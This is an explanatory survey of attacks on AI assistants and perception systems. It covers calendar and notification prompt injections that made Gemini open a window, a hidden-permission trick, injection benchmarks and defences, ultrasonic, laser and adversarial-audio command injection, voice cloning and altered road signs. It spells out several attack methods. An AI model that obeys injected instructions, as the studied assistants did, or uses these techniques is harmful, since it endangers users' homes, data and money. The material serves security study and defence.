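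Google had anticipated some of this. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent directly. Nassi and his colleagues got round these limits with a delayed trigger, a technique the researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. In the invitation's title, they instructed Gemini to do nothing at first and to act when the user next said something ordinary, such as "thanks". Gemini read out the appointments, the user thanked it, and the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the window. The delay moved the command into a turn the user had started. The researchers used other invitations to switch on the boiler or the lights.

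The team published videos but no success rate, so the study shows that the attack was possible and not how reliably it worked. It sorts 14 scenarios into five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user in one conversation, for instance by adding insults, advertising or a phishing link.
- Long-term memory poisoning plants false information that the assistant keeps for later conversations.
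- Tool misuse makes an agent abuse its own tools, as when the calendar agent deletes an appointment.
- Automatic agent invocation uses text that one agent has read to start another, as with the window.
- Automatic app invocation opens other apps on an Android phone, such as Zoom, which then streams the user's camera to the attacker.

Not all 14 attacks were new demonstrations. Rehberger had already shown the disinformation attack, and the paper describes a self-spreading email worm only as something an attacker could build. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, adds that a poisoned invitation can take effect again whenever the user asks about the calendar, though this is not guaranteed.

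A resident can easily undo most of what an assistant does in a home, such as turning on a lamp, but opening a window is more serious because a burglar could climb in. Other scenarios in the study revealed the titles of meetings or the rough location of the phone, which could help a burglar work out when the resident is out. If an assistant can unlock the front door, an intruder may not need to get past the lock's face recognition.

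### How the study scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, using a method adapted from car security that combines a threat's impact with its likelihood. Impact is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The table shows the scores for the window attack before and after the team's proposed defences.

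| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (the assistant's internal design) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
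| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Average | 2.50, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |
| Risk | Critical | Medium |

The impact is critical in both columns because it equals the highest damage rating. The team rated the financial damage of an open window as negligible, the operational damage as minor and the safety damage as severe. It rated the privacy damage as critical because someone could photograph the resident through the window.

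The researchers chose these scores themselves, and small changes would alter the result. "Very likely" starts at 2.4, so taking one point off any factor in the first column would lower the average to 2.33 and the risk to "very high". The score also measures how easy an attack is, not how many people would want to carry it out, so it is not a forecast of how often windows will open. The headline figure of 73% is slightly off as well, since the text rates ten of the 14 threats as high or worse, which is 71%. The 73% would fit 11 out of 15, which is the count if the Zoom attack is included twice, as the paper's table lists it once by calendar and once by email.

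With the defences, all 14 threats fall to medium risk or below. The defences include keeping agents' contexts apart, limiting chains of tool calls and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. But the second column contains estimates, not test results. "Unlikely" ends at 1.2, and one more point would put the window attack back at high risk.

### Google's fixes and the next attack

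The team reported its findings to Google in February 2025. Before publication, Google added confirmations for risky operations, stricter handling of links, and a classifier to detect injected instructions. It said it had rerun the original attacks with many variations to check the fixes. Google's statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although one of the attacks had actually opened a window.

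One of the three authors, Or Yair, then tried to get past the new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by SafeBreach, the security company where he works, describes how he planted instructions in phone notifications, which can come from WhatsApp, Slack or a text message. The old delayed trigger now failed every time. Through trial and error, he found that Gemini would still open the window if it had apparently asked for permission and the user had said yes.

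His injected text made Gemini add that request to the conversation in a form the user would not notice or understand, along with a harmless question. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, Gemini took it as permission to open the window. The confirmation step gave no protection because the user did not know what they were approving. The method also let Yair store a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task, neither of which he had managed in the calendar study.

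Yair reported the attack on 17 August 2025, less than two weeks after the calendar study made the news. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped it. Yair is an expert, but he did not need months of preparation or a cluster of processors. His success makes the team's estimate look optimistic, but does not refute it, because Google had not adopted exactly the defences in the table.

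According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Google declined in October 2025 to fix a reported problem in which a model can read text hidden in emails and calendar invitations, and regarded it as social engineering rather than a flaw.

### How well models resist in 2026

As with injected video, testing with a fixed set of attacks can mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences adaptively, changing the wording after each failure. The attacks' success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

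In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant performed the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. In scenarios where assistants used tools, some involving home automation, the rate across all models was 4.8%.

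Despite these seemingly low rates, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, though a more skilful attacker could exceed them.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a more skilful attacker in November 2026. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams that share notes on what has worked. Each agent has up to 20 tries per scenario, for a maximum of 320. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the booking system's reply contains text meant to make the assistant record a set of health readings. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every try.

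| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker in these tests. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. So a good result can become outdated when a better attacker appears, even if the model under test hasn't changed.

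The results do not show how often an attack on a finished product would succeed. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google places around its models. They also chose harmless goals, which a model should be less likely to refuse than an order to open a window. Their attackers received a score after every attempt, whereas someone who sends a calendar invitation normally gets no feedback, though they could practise on their own account first.

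Anthropic has published better figures for its own models. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though a true success rate of about 2% could also produce that result. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

An assistant's resistance to attack can depend more on its setting than on its model. According to VentureBeat, the earlier Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

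Comparisons between companies need particular care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models, so the same test may not be equally hard for every company's models.

### Attempts on real users

Attackers have started trying injections outside the laboratory. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Kurakin and colleagues mention that scientists also use injections, hiding requests for a favourable review in their papers in case the reviewer relies on AI.

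Finding such a text shows that somebody tried, but not that an assistant obeyed. Researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the notification attack on real victims, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. There also appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using injected text to operate devices in a stranger's home. Victims might not recognise such an attack, because a window that opens after a chat with an assistant looks like a malfunction, and thousands of attacks in the competition left no sign in the assistant's reply.

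### Filters, training and separate privileges

Google protects Gemini with several defences, including classifiers, reminders for the model to stay on the user's task, removal of suspicious links and requests for confirmation. The classifiers are separate models that check incoming text and block whatever looks like an injection. A company can update them centrally without retraining the assistant, as Google did after the notification attack.

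A classifier can block only what it recognises, and it must let ordinary messages through. If it wrongly blocked 1% of them, someone who receives 100 messages a day would lose about one a day. In the tests for *INFUSE*, classifiers designed for conversations worked poorly on instructions embedded in an assistant's surroundings. Giving the assistant stricter written instructions was the most effective single defence tested, but the effect on the assistant's ordinary work varied between models.

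Outer defences do not stop every attack either. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections switched on, using 80 scenarios from an older benchmark. A smaller version of their attack succeeded in six scenarios within 25 tries. The scenarios and the attacker differed from those in the main test, so the result does not show how much the protections helped.

Developers can also train the assistant on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. SecurityWeek reports that an automated adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which had been trained this way. The results for later Gemini models in the table suggest further progress, though those models also differ in other ways. Google DeepMind (2025) says the training did not significantly reduce performance on normal tasks, but also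 that "no model is completely immune". OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Separation of privileges assumes that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text. Kurakin and colleagues cite two designs of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. FIDES labels data by how trusted its source is and uses the labels to block risky actions.

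For the question about the week's events, the plan would be to fetch the calendar and summarise it. An injected title could still corrupt the summary, but the plan contains no step that opens a window, and the software will not add one in response to a title. The delayed trigger would also fail if the planning model never reads the summary. Gemini lacked this protection in early 2025 because the calendar agent's output went straight to the orchestrator.

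Writing the plan before anyone has read the email makes the assistant less flexible. If a user asks it to do whatever the plumber's email says, the plan cannot include the right steps, because they depend on what the email contains.

Kurakin and colleagues did not test these designs, so their results do not show how separation compares with training or filters against the same attacker. The argument for separation is still stronger, because separation does not depend on recognising every attack. Kurakin and colleagues, like Dziemian and colleagues, conclude that training the model is not enough and that the system around it also needs defences.

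Users can separate privileges in a simple way themselves by reviewing an assistant's permissions and keeping only those they need, as Nassi and colleagues advise. An assistant that can read the calendar but has no access to Google Home could not open the window, though it might still give its owner a false summary.

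## Spoken commands, hidden sounds and cloned voices

An attacker can give a voice assistant instructions through its microphone as well as through a calendar entry. Anyone whose signal reaches the microphone can try this, and the owner may hear nothing unusual.

### From sound to command

A microphone produces a voltage that follows the air pressure, and the device measures this voltage thousands of times a second. Speech-recognition software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and calculates how much energy each slice has at each pitch. The result is a grid of numbers, much like a digital image, and a neural network predicts words from it.

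The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, had a word error rate of 2.7% on clear audiobook recordings and 5.2% on a harder set.

Older assistants work as a pipeline, as *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes. A program on the device listens for a wake word such as "Alexa". A recogniser, often on the company's servers, turns the rest of the speech into text, and another program carries out the matching command. Some devices check whether the wake word is in the owner's voice, but the recogniser typically accepts speech from anyone.

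A large audio-language model takes in sound directly. Some of these models replace each moment of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list of sound tokens, which the language model processes alongside text tokens. Others convert the sound into embeddings and place them among the word embeddings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, explain that taking in sound directly avoids the delay of a pipeline and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice.

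A pipeline has one security advantage: software can inspect the transcript before anything acts on it, though this helps only if the transcript is accurate. Zorz (2026), in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, describes a tampered speech-to-text model with a hidden trigger. When one particular person speaks, the model alters the transcript so that it contains an instruction for an AI agent to move money. The attack needs two minutes of real audio and works only if the victim is using the tampered model.

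### How a microphone picks up a command in ultrasound

People cannot hear sounds above about 20 kilohertz (20,000 vibrations a second), and voice assistants filter them out. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues got commands past this filter by exploiting a small flaw in microphones. Ideally, a microphone's output is proportional to its input. A real one adds a little of the input's square:

s_out = A·s_in + B·s_in²

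Let m(t) be the waveform of a spoken command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier:

s_in = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Every part of this signal is too high to hear. But the square of a cosine is always positive, and averages one half, so squaring the signal leaves a slowly changing part:

(B/2)(1 + m)² = B/2 + B·m + (B/2)·m²

The middle term is the original command at an ordinary speech frequency. The first term is a constant, and the last is a distortion.

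If the command is a single tone of 1 kilohertz and the carrier is at 30 kilohertz, the transmitted sound contains 29, 30 and 31 kilohertz. Squaring produces the differences between these frequencies, 1 and 2 kilohertz. The 1-kilohertz tone is the command, and the 2-kilohertz tone is distortion a quarter as strong. The assistant's filter comes after the microphone, so it removes the ultrasound but lets the new audible-band signal through.

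Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 16 products with seven speech-recognition systems, and it worked on nearly all of them. They made an iPhone start a video call and changed the navigation in an Audi. The attack worked only at distances of 2 to 175 centimetres, depending on the device. An Apple Watch obeyed a command to turn on airplane mode every time in office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), another team reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

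Turning up the volume extends the range only up to a point. Loudspeakers have the same flaw as microphones, so a powerful ultrasonic loudspeaker starts to produce the command audibly itself. One team spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage and reached about 7.6 metres.

### What manufacturers could fix

The best fix is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well, so such a microphone was possible in 2017. Owners of other devices cannot easily add this protection. A filter would have to sit before the amplifier, and *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on shielding microphones with specially shaped materials, notes that altering commercial microphones and attaching external filters are both difficult.

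Software can look for the distortion that the squaring leaves. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on ten recordings, and it correctly classified all 14 test recordings, seven of which were attacks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that catches only two-thirds of attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

Ultrasound attacks have continued to develop. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent commands through solid materials instead of air, so they didn't need a clear path to the device. They also designed a defence that plays ultrasound to disrupt hidden commands without affecting normal speech. No general fix has ended these attacks, although there appears to be no confirmed case of criminals using them.

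### Talking to a microphone with light

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Light Commands* that an attacker could use a laser to send commands through a closed window to a smart speaker visible from the street. They varied the beam's brightness in the same pattern as the sound of a spoken command, and the microphone produced the corresponding voltage.

In a typical small microphone, a thin membrane moves with the air pressure, and a chip turns the movement into a voltage. Light on the membrane appears to make it vibrate, probably because the material warms and cools as the brightness changes. Light can also generate a current directly in the chip. To separate the two effects, the team opened a microphone and aimed a tiny spot of light at each part. The signal was strongest when the light hit the chip. After the team covered the chip with opaque resin, light aimed at it had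 no effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. Both effects probably contribute in a complete device.

The researchers tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device correctly recognised four different commands three times in a row. At close range, the attack succeeded on all 17. Two smart speakers obeyed at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor, with a beam no stronger than US law allows for a laser pointer. Phones and tablets needed stronger light and had a maximum range of only 5 to 20 metres, even though the team used a voice the device already knew.

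What the smart speaker was allowed to control mattered more than the distance of the attack. The team used light to unlock front doors, open garage doors and start cars linked to the owner's account. Smart speakers had voice recognition off by default, and some systems that required a spoken PIN allowed repeated guesses.

The attacker needs a direct line of sight to the microphone and must aim carefully, and the owner may notice the spot of light or hear the assistant reply. The researchers' Light Commands website reports no sign of malicious use. It suggests shielding the microphone from direct light, having the assistant ask the user a random question before a risky action, and comparing the signals from several microphones, since a single beam reaches only one of them.

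Many newer devices have several microphones, which protected them from the original laser attack. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, found that a single beam widened to cover several microphones did not wake such devices. They then used a separate beam for each microphone and succeeded on all 29 models they tested, including an iPhone 15 and the control panel of a Tesla Model Y. Requiring a PIN for doors and limiting wrong guesses is a more durable defence, because it works however the command reached the microphone.

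### A recording that gives orders

Both of these attacks deliver an ordinary spoken command in an unusual way. An altered recording can instead manipulate an assistant without containing any command that a person or a speech recogniser would find. For example, when someone asks the assistant to summarise a recorded meeting or identify a song, the recording can make it do something else.

Chen and colleagues built such recordings with a method called AudioHijack. The attacker controls only the recording or audio stream and does not know what the user will ask. This is indirect prompt injection through sound, and like a poisoned calendar invitation, it works because the AI system treats data as instructions.

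AudioHijack makes the model begin its reply with a sentence the attacker has chosen, such as an announcement that it will download a file. The model then tends to continue in line with its own words and call the download tool. To find the right change to the sound, the attacker's software minimises a combined loss:

L = L_reply + α·L_echo + β·L_attention

The first term is small when the model is likely to give the chosen reply. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous and make the model pay attention to the recording, and α and β set their relative importance. Here the attacker makes the loss for one particular wrong answer small, rather than making the loss for the right answer large as in the earlier formula for adversarial examples.

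Models that use a fixed list of sound tokens make this search harder. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the nearest token the same, but occasionally switches it to another, so the software has no gradual improvement to follow. Chen and colleagues replaced the abrupt choice of token with a smooth approximation during the search.

Not knowing the request in advance is another obstacle, because a recording made for one request often fails with another. The team therefore trained each recording on 100 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They also added the attention term, which penalises recordings that the model gives too little weight. In a comparison on one model, recordings trained on a single request succeeded with 18% to 65% of new requests, while those trained on many succeeded with more than 77%.

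### Hiding the change as an echo

Adding a small signal to a recording often creates an electronic hiss. AudioHijack changes the recording's echoes instead. In a room, a listener hears each sound directly and then more faintly as it bounces off the walls. Software can imitate this with convolution, which adds many delayed and weakened copies of a sound to the original. Chen and colleagues started with the echo pattern of a real room and adjusted it about every fifth of a second until the model gave the chosen reply.

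The echo is audible, despite the headline of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, but listeners are supposed to find it normal. Chen and colleagues judged how natural it sounds with computed measures of sound quality, on which their method scored better than added noise. They compared each altered recording with a version that already had natural echo, so the scores do not show how different it sounds from the original. They did not ask people to listen, so their claim that users would notice nothing is untested.

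### How often AudioHijack worked

Across 13 models, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the intended misbehaviour, such as refusing the user's request, spreading false information or misusing tools. SpeechGPT was a clear exception. It misbehaved in 15% to 42% of trials, probably because its coarse set of only 1,000 sound tokens gives the attacker fewer useful changes to choose from.

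Only three of the models could use tools. The most harmful test was to make a model read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. This worked in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral Mini. The rate was lower on Voxtral Mini mainly because it often asked for confirmation before sending the email.

An attacker can succeed by altering only part of a recording. In a test on the smallest model, changing 15 seconds of a one-minute recording worked 97% of the time, making the model claim that it could not hear the audio. In a ten-minute recording, changing 15 seconds worked 58% of the time, and changing 30 seconds worked 89% of the time. The search for effective changes took less than two hours on two graphics processors.

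The team then sent recordings to three commercial models, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The table shows how often each misbehaved.

| Attacker's goal | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Spread false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
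| Give the user a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a strange persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These percentages apply only to recordings that had already worked on a model running on the team's own computers, so an attacker starting from nothing would succeed less often. The researchers also defined the tools themselves, so the trials show that commercial models can be hijacked, but not that anyone took over a finished assistant with a customer's real email account. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both companies.

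The method requires the internal parameters of the target model or a closely related one. For the Azure model and Voxtral Mini, the team made the recordings using openly available versions. Voxtral Small was harder to attack because it shares only its audio component with the model used for the search, and it was the most resistant on five of the six goals. Models whose developers publish no related version are better protected from this method, at least until someone finds a way to search using only the model's replies.

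### Does it work through a loudspeaker?

Chen and colleagues supplied their recordings as digital files and did not test them through a loudspeaker in a room. Their paper contains no experiment with a live voice chat, although AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* says the team also injected sound into one. Playing a sound aloud can destroy a carefully calculated pattern in it, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

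Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested a related attack through the air. They played noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model. Noise designed only for digital files never worked, so they redesigned it to survive random shifts in time, background sound and the loss of some frequencies. With all three precautions, the model produced the intended words in all ten outputs. Without the precaution against background sound, the rate was 70%.

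The experiment shows that the pattern can still work after being played through a real loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, but it covered only one laptop, one phone and one model. The researchers had full access to the model's parameters. They also tested the model alone, whereas a finished assistant may have a separate wake-word detector and require a password before sending money.

Attackers don't always need calculated noise to fool a model. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added an ordinary spoken remark to recordings, such as someone saying they had heard a dog bark, then asked questions that assumed the absent sound was there. When the sound was plausible for the scene, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false claim 79.65% of the time. The misleading question was the main cause, since it fooled the model 71.07% of the time without the remark. Users checking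 a recording can avoid such questions by asking whether a sound is present before asking when or where it occurred.

### Defences against altered audio

Chen and colleagues tested several defences against AudioHijack. Warning the model about injections and showing it examples reduced the attack's success by less than seven percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of ordinary replies. This check had particular trouble with refusals, which look like normal behaviour. Filtering or resampling the sound and checking whether the model's predictions changed worked little better than guessing.

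The most successful detector measured the model's attention to the recording and to the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the team weakened the attention term to avoid detection, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. A company can run this detector on its own models but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

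Compression looks more promising against noise played through the air. When Sadasivan and colleagues passed their iPhone recording through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs audio, the attack failed at every setting. Changing the recording's sample rate also stopped it. But the attack was not designed to withstand either defence, and the team expects that an attacker who prepared for them could adapt, just as the team had adapted its noise to work when played in a room. Asking the user to confirm an action does not depend on detecting the altered sound, and it already made Voxtral Mini harder to exploit. However, confirmation can fail if the user does not see the actual action, as happened in the notification attack on Gemini.

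### How a computer recognises a voice

Speaker verification checks who is talking, unlike speech recognition, which transcribes the words. It compares voice embeddings much as a face lock compares face embeddings. Engineers train the network that produces them on many recordings of each person, so that the embedding depends on the voice and not on the words.

ECAPA-TDNN, an influential network from 2020, had an equal error rate of 0.87% on interviews with celebrities. This means that at the threshold where it accepted strangers and rejected genuine speakers at the same rate, it accepted nearly one stranger in a hundred, far more than Face ID does. A stricter threshold would reject more genuine customers, especially those with a cold or a bad phone line.

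The test also used other people's natural voices, not clones. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used embeddings from a network trained to verify speakers to control which voice a speech generator produced. The generator needed only a few seconds of someone's speech to imitate a voice that was not in its training data. The embedding that identifies a customer can therefore also be used to clone their voice, and a clone that reproduces the embedding well will pass the comparison.

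Microsoft's VALL-E needed a three-second sample to clone a voice in 2023, and OpenAI's Voice Engine needed 15 seconds in 2024. Longer samples generally capture more of a person's accent and rhythm, but a voicemail greeting or a short video may be enough, so keeping one's voice secret is not a practical defence.

### Why detectors struggle with new clones

A bank can add a detector for synthetic speech, which serves the same purpose as liveness detection for faces. Researchers compare such detectors in a public competition called ASVspoof. In the 2024 edition, the best system allowed to use outside training data had an equal error rate of about 2.6%. If 10 of 100,000 callers used a clone, a detector with that error rate would probably catch all 10, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,600 genuine callers.

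Detectors can perform much worse on recordings from outside the competition. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) collected real and fake recordings of politicians and celebrities from the internet. One detector's equal error rate rose from around 4% on ASVspoof data to more than 33% on these recordings. A later collection, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), contains fakes that circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 48% lower on its audio than on older benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

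A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, such as slight errors in fine detail at high pitches. A new generator may leave different traces, and a detector that relies on the old ones will miss its recordings. The detector may also have learned irrelevant differences, such as shorter silences in the fake recordings it was trained on.

Phone calls remove some of the evidence that a voice is fake, because a traditional phone line carries frequencies only up to about 3.4 kilohertz. Compression then distorts real and fake voices alike. Developers can prepare for this by training detectors on compressed speech. In the 2021 ASVspoof competition, the best system for speech sent over phone networks had an equal error rate of 1.32%. The best result in a separate task, with compressed audio and a wider range of generators and recordings, was 15.64%. This suggests that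 a known phone line is easier to prepare for than an unknown generator.

### Voice login and fraud by phone

In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get through the voice check on his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The bank replied that the check was optional, was one of several layers of security and was safer than traditional security questions. It may be safer, since criminals can often buy or guess the answers to such questions, but that does not make a voice a good password. In November 2024 a BBC reporter got through voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a clone of her own voice. Both cases were demonstrations done with the account holder's cooperation.

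In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, then chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large financial companies to ask how they protected voice login against cloning. His letters did not require them to stop using voice login. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling set no standard for voice login. In March 2024 OpenAI, which was developing voice-cloning software, recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts.

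Criminals can also use a cloned voice to deceive a person instead of a recognition system. In early 2025, fraudsters imitating the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, phoned some of the country's richest business people. They asked for money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred almost one million euros. Italian police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it. A better detector at his bank's voice login would not have helped, because Moratti, the genuine customer, made the payment himself. Calling the minister's office on a number from an independent source would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the clone was.

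## Altered road signs and what production cars make of them

Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen, and anyone at the roadside can change what that camera sees. Since 2017 researchers have fooled sign-reading models with stickers, projected pictures and transparent ink, but they have mostly tested models they trained or downloaded themselves. Production cars gave different results. Attempts to hide a real sign nearly always failed in a 2024 test on four cars, but attempts to make a false sign appear nearly always worked in a 2025 test on two cars.

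### From a camera frame to a dashboard symbol

In most systems, a detector first draws a box around any sign in the picture and a classifier then decides which sign it is, as Yuan, Li and colleagues explain in *ITPATCH* (2024). Some networks do both in one pass, which is faster. Others first pick out regions likely to contain a sign and then examine each one, which is usually more accurate.

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 50 metres before a sign in less than four seconds. A camera that records 20 frames a second takes about 75 pictures in that time. The sign is tiny in the early pictures and appears at an increasingly sharp angle in the last ones. Tracking software links the detections in successive frames to one sign, so the system does not lose track of the sign if it misses it in a single frame. The system may also take a vote among several frames before it shows a symbol or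 changes the car's speed.

An attacker can try to hide a real sign, make a false one appear, or have the system mistake one sign for another. Researchers call these hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks.

### Patterns that survive distance, angle and light

A pattern calculated for one stored image often stops working once a camera photographs it. In the earlier two-pixel example, changing each pixel by 0.05 raised the score to +0.05 and changed the answer. If the camera is slightly out of focus, so that each recorded pixel takes a tenth of its brightness from its neighbour, the altered image (0.55, 0.35) becomes (0.53, 0.37), the score falls to −0.05, and the attack fails. A change of 0.10 per pixel still works after the blur, with a score of +0.15, but it is twice as large and so easier to notice.

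Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built this kind of variation into the search. Their method, called expectation over transformation, looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], averaged over random t from T

Here x is the original image and t is a random change in how the camera sees it, such as a new distance, angle or brightness. T is the range of such changes. P is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer y, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original. The number λ is the weight the attacker gives to being inconspicuous. At each step, the software tries a batch of random views and adjusts the pattern to improve the average.

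For solid objects, the transformation t also includes rendering the surface pattern from a given viewpoint. The model classified a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only two. It classified a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. These were white-box attacks on one well-known image classifier. A pattern that has to work from a wider range of views generally needs a larger change to the surface, which is why patterns on road signs tend to be visible to people.

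### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They used a similar search, but added real photographs of signs to the simulated views. They also confined the changes to patches resembling graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

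They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, filmed it with a phone and classified every tenth frame. Their classifier read the sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit in 84.8% of these frames. It read an unaltered stop sign correctly every time.

The researchers tested the attack on a classifier they had trained themselves on 17 types of sign, not on a production car's system. They cut the sign out of each frame by hand, so the attack did not have to fool a detector. When they cropped the pictures less carefully, the rate fell to 70%.

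*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon challenged the work of Eykholt's team, using data the team had shared. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to a detector called YOLO. Other researchers put the pattern on the camera instead of the sign. For *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a team hid a stop sign from a Tesla Model X's driver-assistance system by putting red film over the car's front camera. That attack requires access to the car, and someone with that access has simpler ways to cause harm.

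### The phantoms of 2020

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues fooled driver-assistance systems with ordinary pictures of signs and people, either projected onto a surface or inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard. They didn't need to calculate any pattern. A stop sign that appeared on a billboard for an eighth of a second made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road, and a projected pedestrian made it brake.

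The same tricks produced only false notifications from the Mobileye 630, a system that warns the driver. Vumetric's news summary *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that a 0.42-second flash reliably fooled the Tesla, so the shorter flash may not have worked every time.

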